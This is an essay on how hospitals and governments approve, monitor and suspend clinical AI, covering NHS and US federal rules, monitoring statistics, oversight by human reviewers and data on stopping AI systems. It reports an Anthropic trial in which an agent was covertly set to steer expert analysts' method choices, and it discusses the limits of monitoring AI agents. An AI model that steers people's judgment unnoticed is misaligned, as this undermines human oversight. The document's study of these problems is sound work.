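England's National Health Service uses two standards to divide the work of approval between supplier and deployer. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that both must assess the risks. Throughout development, the manufacturer must also keep clinical safety documentation and have an appointed clinical safety officer. Care organisations have clinical safety officers too, and the two groups now have thousands between them.

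The division makes sense because each side can see hazards that the other cannot. The supplier of the deterioration alert can work out which kinds of patient its model is likely to miss, but only the hospital can find out whether nurses on a particular ward have stopped doing their own checks and would not notice those patients. Separate assessments also prevent the hospital from filing the supplier's paperwork as its own.

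It is less clear how binding the standards are. NHS England calls them mandatory on its consultation page, but the supporting information to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies must "have regard to" them. Such a duty generally lets a body depart from a standard if it has considered the standard and has good reason. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions. The current versions date from 2018 and were still active when NHS England consulted on them in 2026, with a closing date of 11 September.

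NHS England also held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they consistently found enforcement insufficient and asked for clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. They listed AI governance among the gaps and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Even with a title and a set of documents, a safety officer who objects to a launch can therefore still depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

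### Pilots and waivers in the US government

The US government specifies in more detail who may make exceptions. Its rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The memorandum binds federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and its hospitals, but not private hospitals. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI for diagnosing patients or assessing their risk is high-impact, so a deterioration alert in a veterans' hospital normally would be too.

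For high-impact uses, an agency must follow minimum practices that include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training and suitable human oversight. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the impact assessment. The comments then go to an official who signs to accept the risk. OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the mission outcome.

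In a hospital, this description would fit the head of inpatient services better than the patient-safety officer. A manager who has signed for a risk cannot later claim that it was somebody else's, which is an advantage of this arrangement. But it also makes the independent reviewer an adviser and gives the decision to the person who most needs the system to run. If her superiors judge her on freed beds, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that she will give the reviewer's comments little weight.

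Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, the people affected can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices anyway where this is practicable.

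OMB gives no figure for "limited". An agency could call a three-month trial at two sites a pilot, but it could also try to justify that label for a two-year trial at 30 sites. The chief AI officer who judges this is responsible for promoting AI adoption as well as governing it.

OMB is stricter about waivers, which excuse a particular system from one or more of the minimum practices. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer may not delegate that power. The officer has to determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver needs fresh certification every year, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary. A pilot needs only the certification, so an agency can avoid the minimum practices more easily by calling its system a pilot than by applying for a waiver.

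Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems complied, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any uses that fell short. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

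Other agencies exempted systems by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, since office assistants are seldom used to make safety decisions. Few waivers were in use. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document-search tool from independent review, even though the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact.

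The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its entries in July, months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, DHS's customs agency downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had previously entered. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that by October DHS had still not met even minimal standards of disclosure. The FBI had listed nine deployed high-impact uses in January without completing any of the requirements for them. The Department of Justice, which oversees the FBI, missed the April deadline and had still not published an update when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) appeared.

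The duty to discontinue systems without the required safeguards seems to have had some effect at the VA and the Department of Labor. Elsewhere it depended on agencies to report their own non-compliance, and outsiders could not tell whether such a system had kept running after April.

### How a pilot grows without a new decision

A pilot can turn into routine use without anyone approving the change. Suppose the hospital tries its alert on two wards that together admit 40 patients a week. A safety officer reads all 40 records to look for patients the alert missed. The trial goes well, a neighbouring ward asks to join, and the project team sees no reason to refuse. After a year the alert covers twelve wards with 240 admissions a week. The officer still has time for only 40 records, so her chance of seeing any one failure has fallen from certainty to one in six. Nobody chose to reduce supervision,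 and no single extra ward was important enough for the team to consult the committee again.

OMB's memorandum partly addresses this problem by requiring an agency to reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", which can include a change in the context or scope of its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Extending a system from surgical wards to a children's ward would probably qualify. Adding one more surgical ward would not, so an agency might add ten, one at a time, without having to reassess the system.

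An AI system can have many more users, in more roles, in routine use than in its pilot, even when senior doctors authorise it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, that summarises patients' records and answers questions about them. The hospital's medical direction collectively authorised it for live use. Twenty-eight senior physicians volunteered for the pilot, which lasted a month. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it between May and October 2025.

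The routine users differed from the pilot's volunteers, who for most of the pilot also had a more limited system. It could search only the hospital's own clinical documents until the last week, when the project team switched on the other sources. The team measured whether physicians would use the assistant and chose not to measure its effect on patients. That choice is defensible for an optional tool, but usage is weak evidence for a system that people cannot easily ignore, such as an alarm.

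Supervision also weakened as use grew. During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 eligible answers, or 5.8 per cent, and the volume of feedback fell after the wider launch. Griot and colleagues think that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and they recommend automated monitoring to compensate. A manager who saw only that complaints were falling might conclude that the assistant had improved.

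An approval can also outlast the level of supervision it relied on, sometimes because of a decision about something else. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, where the staff who would check the AI are in short supply. The reduction can also be deliberate, as when Uber went from two operators to one in its test cars before a fatal crash in 2018.

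Meanwhile the hospital becomes dependent on the system. Nurses who trust the alert make fewer rounds, and new nurses never learn the old routine. The finance department notices that the wards need fewer hours for observation and cuts two posts from next year's budget. These changes raise the cost of reversal in Aghion and Tirole's model. When the expansion comes before a committee, refusing it would mean hiring two nurses and retraining the rest, so the members have a strong reason to approve it whatever the evidence shows.

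A hospital could prevent much of this by writing limits into the first approval, including the maximum number of wards, the minimum share of records that someone must check, and an end date. The approval would also bar the finance department from counting any savings before the decision to expand. The end date means that a useful alert would be switched off if the committee failed to meet in time. The committee should therefore have the results, and a date for its decision, several weeks before the pilot ends.

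### Committees as bottlenecks

Safdar's main objection to central control is that a single committee can become a "choke point". Figures from Inova support this concern, since it has about 70 AI features in production and adds 12 or more a month. A committee that met for two hours a month would have at most ten minutes for each new feature and no time for those already running. An overloaded committee may delay approvals, or it may become the rubber stamp that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, leaving the hospital with the paperwork of central control but without the scrutiny.

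Delay can also harm patients. If an alert would save one life a month and a committee takes three months longer than necessary to approve it, three patients will die who could have been saved, and their deaths will not appear in any incident report. A deadline for each decision would help, provided that an overdue case goes to a named executive and is not approved by default.

The claim that slow committees drive staff to unapproved tools is plausible for some systems. Safdar says that clinicians and managers who use ChatGPT or Claude at home want the same efficiency at work, and Emory has responded by providing secure versions. MIT Sloan gave a similar warning about workarounds. Neither offers figures on how much unapproved use a slow committee causes. The argument is also weaker for the systems that most need review. A nurse can open a chatbot on her phone, but she cannot install a deterioration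 alert, which needs a live connection to the hospital's records. The IT department can refuse to connect it until somebody has signed. (Features that suppliers add through updates can still avoid the committee altogether.)

Sending fewer cases to the full committee, as Emory and Montefiore are trying to do, could provide most of the relief. The federal experience suggests that the safety function should assign the low-risk label and give a written reason for every downgrade, because project teams will want the label if it removes most of the work. The safety function could also reopen a random sample of low-risk cases each year to see how many deserved the label.

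Small hospitals have a harder choice. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to assume the staff and expertise of a large academic centre. A hospital with one data analyst cannot run an assurance laboratory, and its specialties cannot spare staff for their own committees. It could save work by using a larger hospital's test results, but the sepsis studies found that a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. It would therefore still have to run the alert silently on its own patients before choosing a setting.

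## Monitoring a system in service

A hospital that has tested its deterioration alert on its own patients knows how well the alert worked during the test, but it needs monitoring to find out whether the alert has since got worse. Somebody has to record what happened to each patient, compare the alert's results with a baseline, judge whether any difference is due to more than chance, and tell a person who can act. That person then has to act. If any of these steps fails, patients are no safer than they would be without monitoring.

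### From measurement to decision

The software logs every alert it sends, but a missed patient enters the figures only if someone identifies the deterioration independently, for instance from intensive care transfers or patient charts. That can take weeks. Treatment can also make an alert that prevents a lot of harm look inaccurate, because if a nurse responds and the patient recovers without collapsing, the data may show a false alarm. The definition of a case also affects the speed of monitoring. At Mass General Brigham, a team that used the quality-reporting definition of sepsis instead of the research definition would wait about two and a half times as long for the same number of cases.

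The comparison can miss a gradual decline if the baseline moves. Suppose the alert's detection rate falls steadily from 80 to 65 per cent over five quarters, and the hospital compares each quarter with the one before. Each comparison then covers a fall of only three percentage points, and a standard statistical test would need more than 1,100 confirmed cases to detect that reliably. A hospital with 40 cases a month would need over two years to collect that many. The baseline should therefore stay at the detection rate on which the approval relied until someone with the power to approve the system changes it.

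A warning then has to reach somebody who can respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this process into the time from an event to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. The paper is about AI companies that monitor their own AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself), but a hospital could measure the same delays. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began, so a faster detector would have saved 15 minutes at most.

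Delay at the last step often has more to do with authority than with speed. If nobody has agreed in advance how bad the results must be before the system is stopped, people argue over whether each warning is serious, and those who would be worse off if it stopped have a reason to ask for more data. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends withdrawing a system when it reaches concrete failure thresholds and naming one person responsible for its safety from end to end. For the alert, the hospital would have to write down the threshold, who receives the warning and how many days that person has to decide.

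### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose the alert detected 80 per cent of deteriorating patients when the hospital approved it, and the rate then suddenly drops to 65 per cent. The hospital sees only a series of detected and missed patients, not the underlying rate, so it needs a rule for how many misses should count as a warning.

The rule depends on two choices. One is how often the hospital will accept a false warning when the alert is still working at 80 per cent. The other is how likely the test should be to notice the fall when it is real, which statisticians call the test's power. Researchers often choose 5 per cent for false warnings and 80 per cent for power. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 from the normal distribution. The number of confirmed cases needed is then

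*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50.

The hospital would raise a warning if the alert missed 15 or more of 50 patients. If the alert still caught 80 per cent of patients, it would miss 10 of the 50 on average and trigger a false warning about 6 per cent of the time (not exactly 5, because the threshold must be a whole number of patients). If its performance had fallen to 65 per cent, it would miss 17.5 on average and trigger the warning about 81 per cent of the time.

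A hospital with 40 confirmed cases a month would need about five weeks to collect 50, and one with five a month would need ten months. Each would miss seven or eight additional patients while it waited (15 per cent of 50). But in ten months the second hospital may have changed its staff and laboratory equipment, which would make the cause harder to find.

Small hospitals could pool their results. If eight of them had the same fault and each tested alone, they would miss about 60 additional patients before all of them had enough cases to detect it. Together they would have 40 cases a month and could detect the fault after missing seven or eight additional patients. Pooling works well for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad update from the supplier. It hides a fault at one site, because a fall to 65 per cent at one of the eight would lower the combined rate only to about 78 per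 cent. A hospital group therefore needs to look at both the combined and the local figures.

The next table changes the acceptable rate of false warnings and keeps the power at 80 per cent. It assumes that the hospital tests one batch of patients after another.

| Chance of a false warning per test | Cases needed | Wait at 40 cases a month | Wait at 5 cases a month | Additional patients missed | False warnings at 40 cases a month if the alert is sound |
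|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 18 days | 5 months | about 4 | 4 a year |
| 5% | 50 | 5 weeks | 10 months | 7 or 8 | 1 every 2 years |
| 1% | 79 | 2 months | 16 months | about 12 | 1 every 16 years |

Whoever picks a row is setting safety policy. By moving from 5 to 20 per cent, a hospital with 40 cases a month would miss about four fewer patients each time the alert's performance declined, but it would investigate about seven more false warnings every two years. That is probably worthwhile if a warning leads to half a day of reading charts, but not if it leads to switching the alert off. The hospital could also use both tests, with the sensitive one prompting a chart review and the stricter one prompting a decision about suspension.

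The 5 per cent convention comes from research, where it is meant to limit false discoveries. An analyst who keeps it as the default in a monitoring program may not realise that it determines how many of these patients the alert will miss. Statistical power matters just as much. At 80 per cent power, one in five declines of this size goes undetected in the first batch, and reducing that to one in twenty would take about 93 cases. The safety function has the best claim to set the minimum detection rate, and it should also choose the error rates, after the analyst has worked out what each choice would mean in patients and hours.

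Waiting for a full batch, even when the first ten cases look bad, limits false warnings. A manager who repeats the test after every patient and reacts to the first "significant" result will get a false warning far more than 5 per cent of the time. Statistical charts designed for continuous checking correct for this, and a hospital that wants to look every day should use one.

### How much monitoring takes place

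Hussein and colleagues report that about two-thirds of US hospitals using predictive models check them for accuracy and half for bias. These figures probably overstate the amount of monitoring, because they do not distinguish a single test before launch from regular checks afterwards, or show whether anyone acted on the results.

In September 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues questioned ten leaders from six Minnesota health systems. *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* (Melton, Trofholz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the session. The leaders were concerned about monitoring whether tools worked, standardising evaluation and preventing clinicians from losing their skills. They wanted dashboards that tracked model performance, and they said that suppliers often gave them too little information to make a decision. Most of their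 AI handled documentation and operations, so they were worried about monitoring before they had many clinical systems.

At the same conference, Benjamin Millmann and Casey Dollison, two nurses at Fairview Health Services in Minneapolis, described using data to reduce excessive alarms. A nurse-led body that decided on alarm settings for the whole organisation proved essential. The data showed which alarms went off too often, but linking changes in settings to patient safety was far harder and took substantial dedicated staff time.

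The number of systems can also grow faster than the staff who check them. If checking each of Inova's roughly 70 AI features took one working day a quarter, the work would occupy slightly more than one full-time analyst. Adding 12 features a month would bring the total to 214 after a year, enough work for between three and four analysts. The one-day figure is an assumption, and many features will be harmless enough to need less. But a hospital that approves 12 features a month without hiring more staff will have to check each one less often.

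Automation moves much of this work to whoever reads the warnings. If 214 properly working systems were each tested monthly with a 5 per cent false-warning rate, the hospital would get about 11 false warnings a month, along with any real ones. AI companies already have this problem on a larger scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, people would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a serious incident. The company could presumably work faster in an emergency, but a hospital with one data analyst might not be able to.

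When a system is updated, the hospital also has to judge the new version while the old one is still running. AEGIS, a framework from Karolinska in Sweden published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, sorts each new version into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection, and has a separate alarm for the version in use.

The separation is useful because a hospital that asks only whether a new version is better can miss a danger to patients. If the alert's detection rate has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent and the new version detects 60 per cent, the hospital will rightly reject the new version. It might then consider the matter closed, although neither version is good enough and the wards need their fallback. A new version that detects 70 per cent would be better than the current one but still well below what the hospital originally approved. An alarm for the version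 in use reveals both problems. But someone with the authority to withdraw the system must receive the alarm, and the value of a "clinical review" verdict depends on the clinicians who carry out the review.

### Testing whether human reviewers have real power

Many organisations also monitor an AI system by relying on a person to check its output case by case, but this check can formally exist without working. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. In their view, a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection by the organisation. A physician with thirty seconds for each case lacks time, and a nurse who sees an alert's score but not the laboratory results behind it lacks evidence. A safety officer who can object but not stop anything lacks authority, and if objecting damages her career,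 she also lacks protection.

Good performance can weaken oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people rely on a system more after each satisfactory experience, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. If one case in 2,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads 40 cases a week would see one about once a year. The Kasneci and Kasneci article is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not establish how common fictional oversight is.

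*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, describes a trial at Anthropic that offers some evidence that even skilled people with time to think can adopt an AI system's preferences. Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to assess a fictional advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting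 the data, and to give way if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. On average, they were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86 − 14). Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives agreement rates of 81 to 92 per cent for the four choices. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed.

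The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes the effect on the overall recommendation as statistically uncertain, with one-sided p-values of 0.037 before adjustment and 0.069 in the main model. The researchers attribute the weaker influence to the fact that analysts by then had numerical results and a fixed threshold for how much the programme had to improve productivity. This modestly supports setting thresholds before anyone consults an AI system, although the agent's earlier influence on the method could also have affected the numbers.

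The trial does not show that the analysts were wrong to agree. Both options were defensible, the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and there was only one task. The analysts also worked with the agent from the start, whereas a reviewer may see only a finished output. The 50 analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 made serious errors of method. Another 11 chose to work without it. They took 90 minutes and 6 made such errors, but they were less experienced, so the groups are not comparable.

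Still, the trial casts doubt on some common ways of checking that a reviewer is independent. One is to ask reviewers whether the judgment was their own. In the trial, 52 per cent of analysts thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. Another is to require a written justification in the reviewer's own words, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for high-stakes uses. But 77 per cent of analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's would be more informative. Many would still change their minds, but the hospital could count how often they did and check who had been right.

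The consequences can be worse when the system is wrong. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. Participants answered difficult questions with AI suggestions that were deliberately false, and they could always say they did not know. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants were not professionals reviewing work in their own field, so a clinician might do better. But a hospital should not assume that a bonus for accuracy would make its reviewers sceptical.

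Planting errors is a direct way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images to measure how often airport screeners notice them, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know. Kasneci and Kasneci also propose measuring how many planted errors reviewers find, how long they spend on each case, and how often they override or escalate.

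Planted errors help because override rates are ambiguous. If a physician accepts 98 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system may be very good or she may hardly be reading them. For the deterioration alert, the hospital could mix old records of missed patients into those the safety officer reads each week. If she finds 30 of 50 planted misses, her detection rate is 60 per cent. If she also finds 12 genuine misses in the same period, there were probably about 20, so she missed about eight. This assumes that the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Her measured detection rate could also be too high, since reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual.

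A perfect score would show only that she can find errors. To learn whether she has authority, the hospital would have to record how many of her objections changed a decision, how long that took and who overruled the rest. Aghion and Tirole's caution about counting refusals applies too, because a safety officer who expects to lose may stop objecting. The hospital can detect this by comparing the errors she privately marks in the planted cases with those she formally reports. If she marks 30 and reports five, more training in reading charts is unlikely to help.

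## Suspending a system and bringing it back

When monitoring shows that the deterioration alert is failing, somebody has to suspend it, which means taking it wholly or partly out of use until it meets stated conditions. Nurses immediately have more work, because they have to watch for deterioration themselves. The benefit of suspension is harder to see, because the patients it protects might have come to no harm anyway.

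### Weighing the risk against the cost of stopping

A simple rule is to suspend a system when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

*p* is the chance that the system will cause serious harm over some period, *H* is the cost of that harm, and *C* is the cost of running the fallback for the same period. Suppose the alert covers twelve wards of 30 patients each. Without it, nurses would check every patient every four hours, at five minutes a check, or 5,400 hours a month. If agency nurses cost $74 an hour, *C* is about $400,000 a month. Suppose also that a serious failure would lead to several deaths and cost everyone affected, including the patients and their families, $50 million. The hospital should suspend the alert if the chance of such a failure is above 400,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or 0.8 per cent a month.

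The head of inpatient services may reach a different answer. She pays for the agency nurses from her budget, so she bears all of *C*, while most of the harm from a failure would fall on patients, insurers and the rest of the hospital. If she bears a tenth of that harm, or $5 million, stopping is worthwhile for her only when the monthly risk is above 8 per cent. At 3 per cent, the expected harm to everyone is $1.5 million a month, which is $1.1 million more than the fallback would cost, but her share is only $150,000. If she keeps the system running, she will probably seem to have been right, because at 3 per cent a month the chance of a year without a serious failure is 0.97¹², or 69 per cent.

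The manager's threshold depends on her share of the harm and her share of the fallback's cost. If the hospital paid nine-tenths of the fallback from a central budget, she would bear a tenth of each and would stop at 0.8 per cent again. A safety officer who bore a tenth of the harm but only a hundredth of the fallback's cost would stop at 0.08 per cent, which is far too early. Moving the decision from the manager to the safety officer may therefore replace a bias towards stopping too late with a bias towards stopping too early, unless the hospital also changes who pays.

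The rule leaves out several things, including the harm patients may suffer under the fallback. If *q* is the chance of serious harm while nurses work without the alert, the hospital should suspend when (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*. With *q* at 1 per cent, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. If *q* is higher than *p*, suspension makes patients less safe, even if it costs nothing.

Stopping a system can also cause an accident. *The Law of Stop* describes a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that was parked overnight in July 2013 on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. But the locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the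 town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. A hospital that switched off its alert at midnight without telling the night nurses to start their own checks would similarly remove one protection before the other was in place.

Nobody knows *p* exactly. After a run of missed patients, the safety officer might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the alert is sound, with a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is broken, with a monthly risk of 10 per cent. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 per cent. This is above the threshold, so she should suspend the alert even though it is probably sound. A committee with the same estimates that voted on whether the alert was broken would leave it running.

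However, if a week's investigation would settle whether the alert is sound, she could suspend it for that week and then restore it only if it is sound. The table compares her options over four weeks, ignoring the cost of the investigation.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the alert running and do not investigate | $545,000 |
| Suspend it for all four weeks | $400,000 |
| Investigate for a week with the alert running | $200,000 |
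| Investigate for a week with the alert suspended | $164,000 |

Most of the saving comes from investigating promptly. The original rule still settles whether to stop the alert during that week.

A critic could also object on moral grounds that the rule adds up costs to different people, as if a saving for the hospital could make up for a patient's death. The critic can still use the rule as a minimum standard, because a hospital that keeps a system running when *p* × *H* is greater than *C* cannot defend the decision even on financial grounds.

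### What has stopped AI systems in practice

The rule assumes that somebody is able to stop the system. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, investigates how often this is true. The data come from the May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, which contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez developed a coding scheme on 80 of them, applied it to the other 1,400, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

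In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A regulator or other executive body | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A provider of infrastructure, such as a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

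People in institutions therefore accounted for 87 per cent of the stops, and built-in switches for 13 per cent. What counts as a stop is not entirely clear, though. The coding rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, such as a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one colliding with a small child. Yet Uber's suspension of its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 counts as a stop. The two cases look alike, so the 80 per cent figure depends partly on how the coders applied that rule.

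Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running, and found that none would have been impossible to stop. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible but not in place: legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology was missing in 126.

The pattern reverses for physical harms, which matter most in safety-critical organisations. Authority was missing in 13 of the 64 cases (20 per cent), and technology was missing in the other 51. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and no technology then available could have stopped the car in time. A manager with the right to suspend Autopilot could not have prevented that crash, although suspending it afterwards might have prevented later ones.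 Of these 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly linked to self-harm or harmful medical advice. The others included 15 involving vehicles and 9 involving robots.

"Authority" in these figures mostly means legal power, such as a law that would allow a court or regulator to make a company use a switch it already has, rather than a power given in a job description. The medical director of the invented hospital may withdraw the alert at any time, so her case would probably belong among the 340 in which a stop was available and unused. Those cases are the most relevant to who decides inside an organisation, but the counts do not show why nobody acted.

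The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. If a company could switch off its own system but no law required it to, one reader might say a stop was available and another that the authority to compel one was missing. Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code every incident independently, and they disagreed about this boundary in 273 of the 972 cases.

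Overall, they gave the same answer on feasibility in 60 per cent of incidents. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For feasibility it was 0.32, which implies that the models would have agreed about 41 per cent of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement closed only a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on what had stopped the system, at 80 per cent with a kappa of 0.46. Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally reviewed the hardest cases. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answers for five.

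The finding that most systems kept running holds up fairly well despite these doubts. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 per cent involved no stop. The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less reliable, because the coding scheme automatically treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 cases. If the real obstacle in those 249 was the lack of reliable screening technology, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 per cent.

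The database also relies on public reports. If a hospital quietly switches off a bad alert before it hurts anyone, journalists are unlikely to report it, so the figures probably undercount successful stops. Perez's results are a reasonable guide to how institutions respond to publicised AI harms, but they reveal little about how often hospitals suspend systems.

### Stopping as an ordinary part of work

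People may fail to stop something even when everyone has the authority to do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the moving steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

Many companies in dangerous industries try to prevent such failures with a written policy that any worker may stop unsafe work, often accompanied by a signed pledge or assertiveness training, on the assumption that stopping is mainly a matter of courage. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, technical conditions and relations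 with other people as well as on a worker's willingness. Written authority to stop helps if these conditions support it. Workers could cite the policy as their reason for stopping, but job security and the support of managers and colleagues also mattered.

People in focus groups describe the decisions they remember, which may be the dramatic ones. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) instead draws on three months of fieldwork at a water utility, where Havinga rode with six repair crews and watched them work. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members, or decided not to.

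By this definition, stops were routine. Plumbers working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and more than half of the days observed included at least one stop. Crews passed jobs back to the dispatchers because another crew had better equipment or more people, because the shift was about to end, or because the repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. They saw this as finding the best way to do the job, although it often also made the work safer. Dispatchers accepted the crews' judgment without asking them to justify it.

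Written checks had much less influence. Nearly every crew said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and others crossed it out, but all did the work in much the same way. Stopping would have achieved nothing, because the next crew would have faced the same item. Havinga saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop. A job lay inside a rail corridor, where the company required a railway observer, and the operator called the dispatchers without opening the checklist. Stopping made sense to the operator because the dispatchers could arrange an observer.

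The study covers one organisation, and its definition includes stops that have little to do with danger. David Provan, who worked on the focus-group study, raised harder cases when he interviewed Havinga for *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. His examples were a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers and an operator who shuts down a nuclear plant. Havinga agreed that difficult decisions exist, but expected that organising work differently could prevent many of them.

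Suspending an alert across a hospital is closer to Provan's examples than to handing over a leaking pipe. The hospital could make suspension more routine by letting the nurse in charge of a ward switch to manual checks for one shift with a telephone call. She would not have to prove that the alert was broken, and a central team would send help if she needed it. The calls would also let the safety officer see patterns that no single nurse could, such as four wards switching in the same week. The main danger is that nurses might switch the alert off just because it was annoying, so the safety officer would need to review the reasons regularly without punishing anyone for calling.

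### Stopping duties in the EU AI Act

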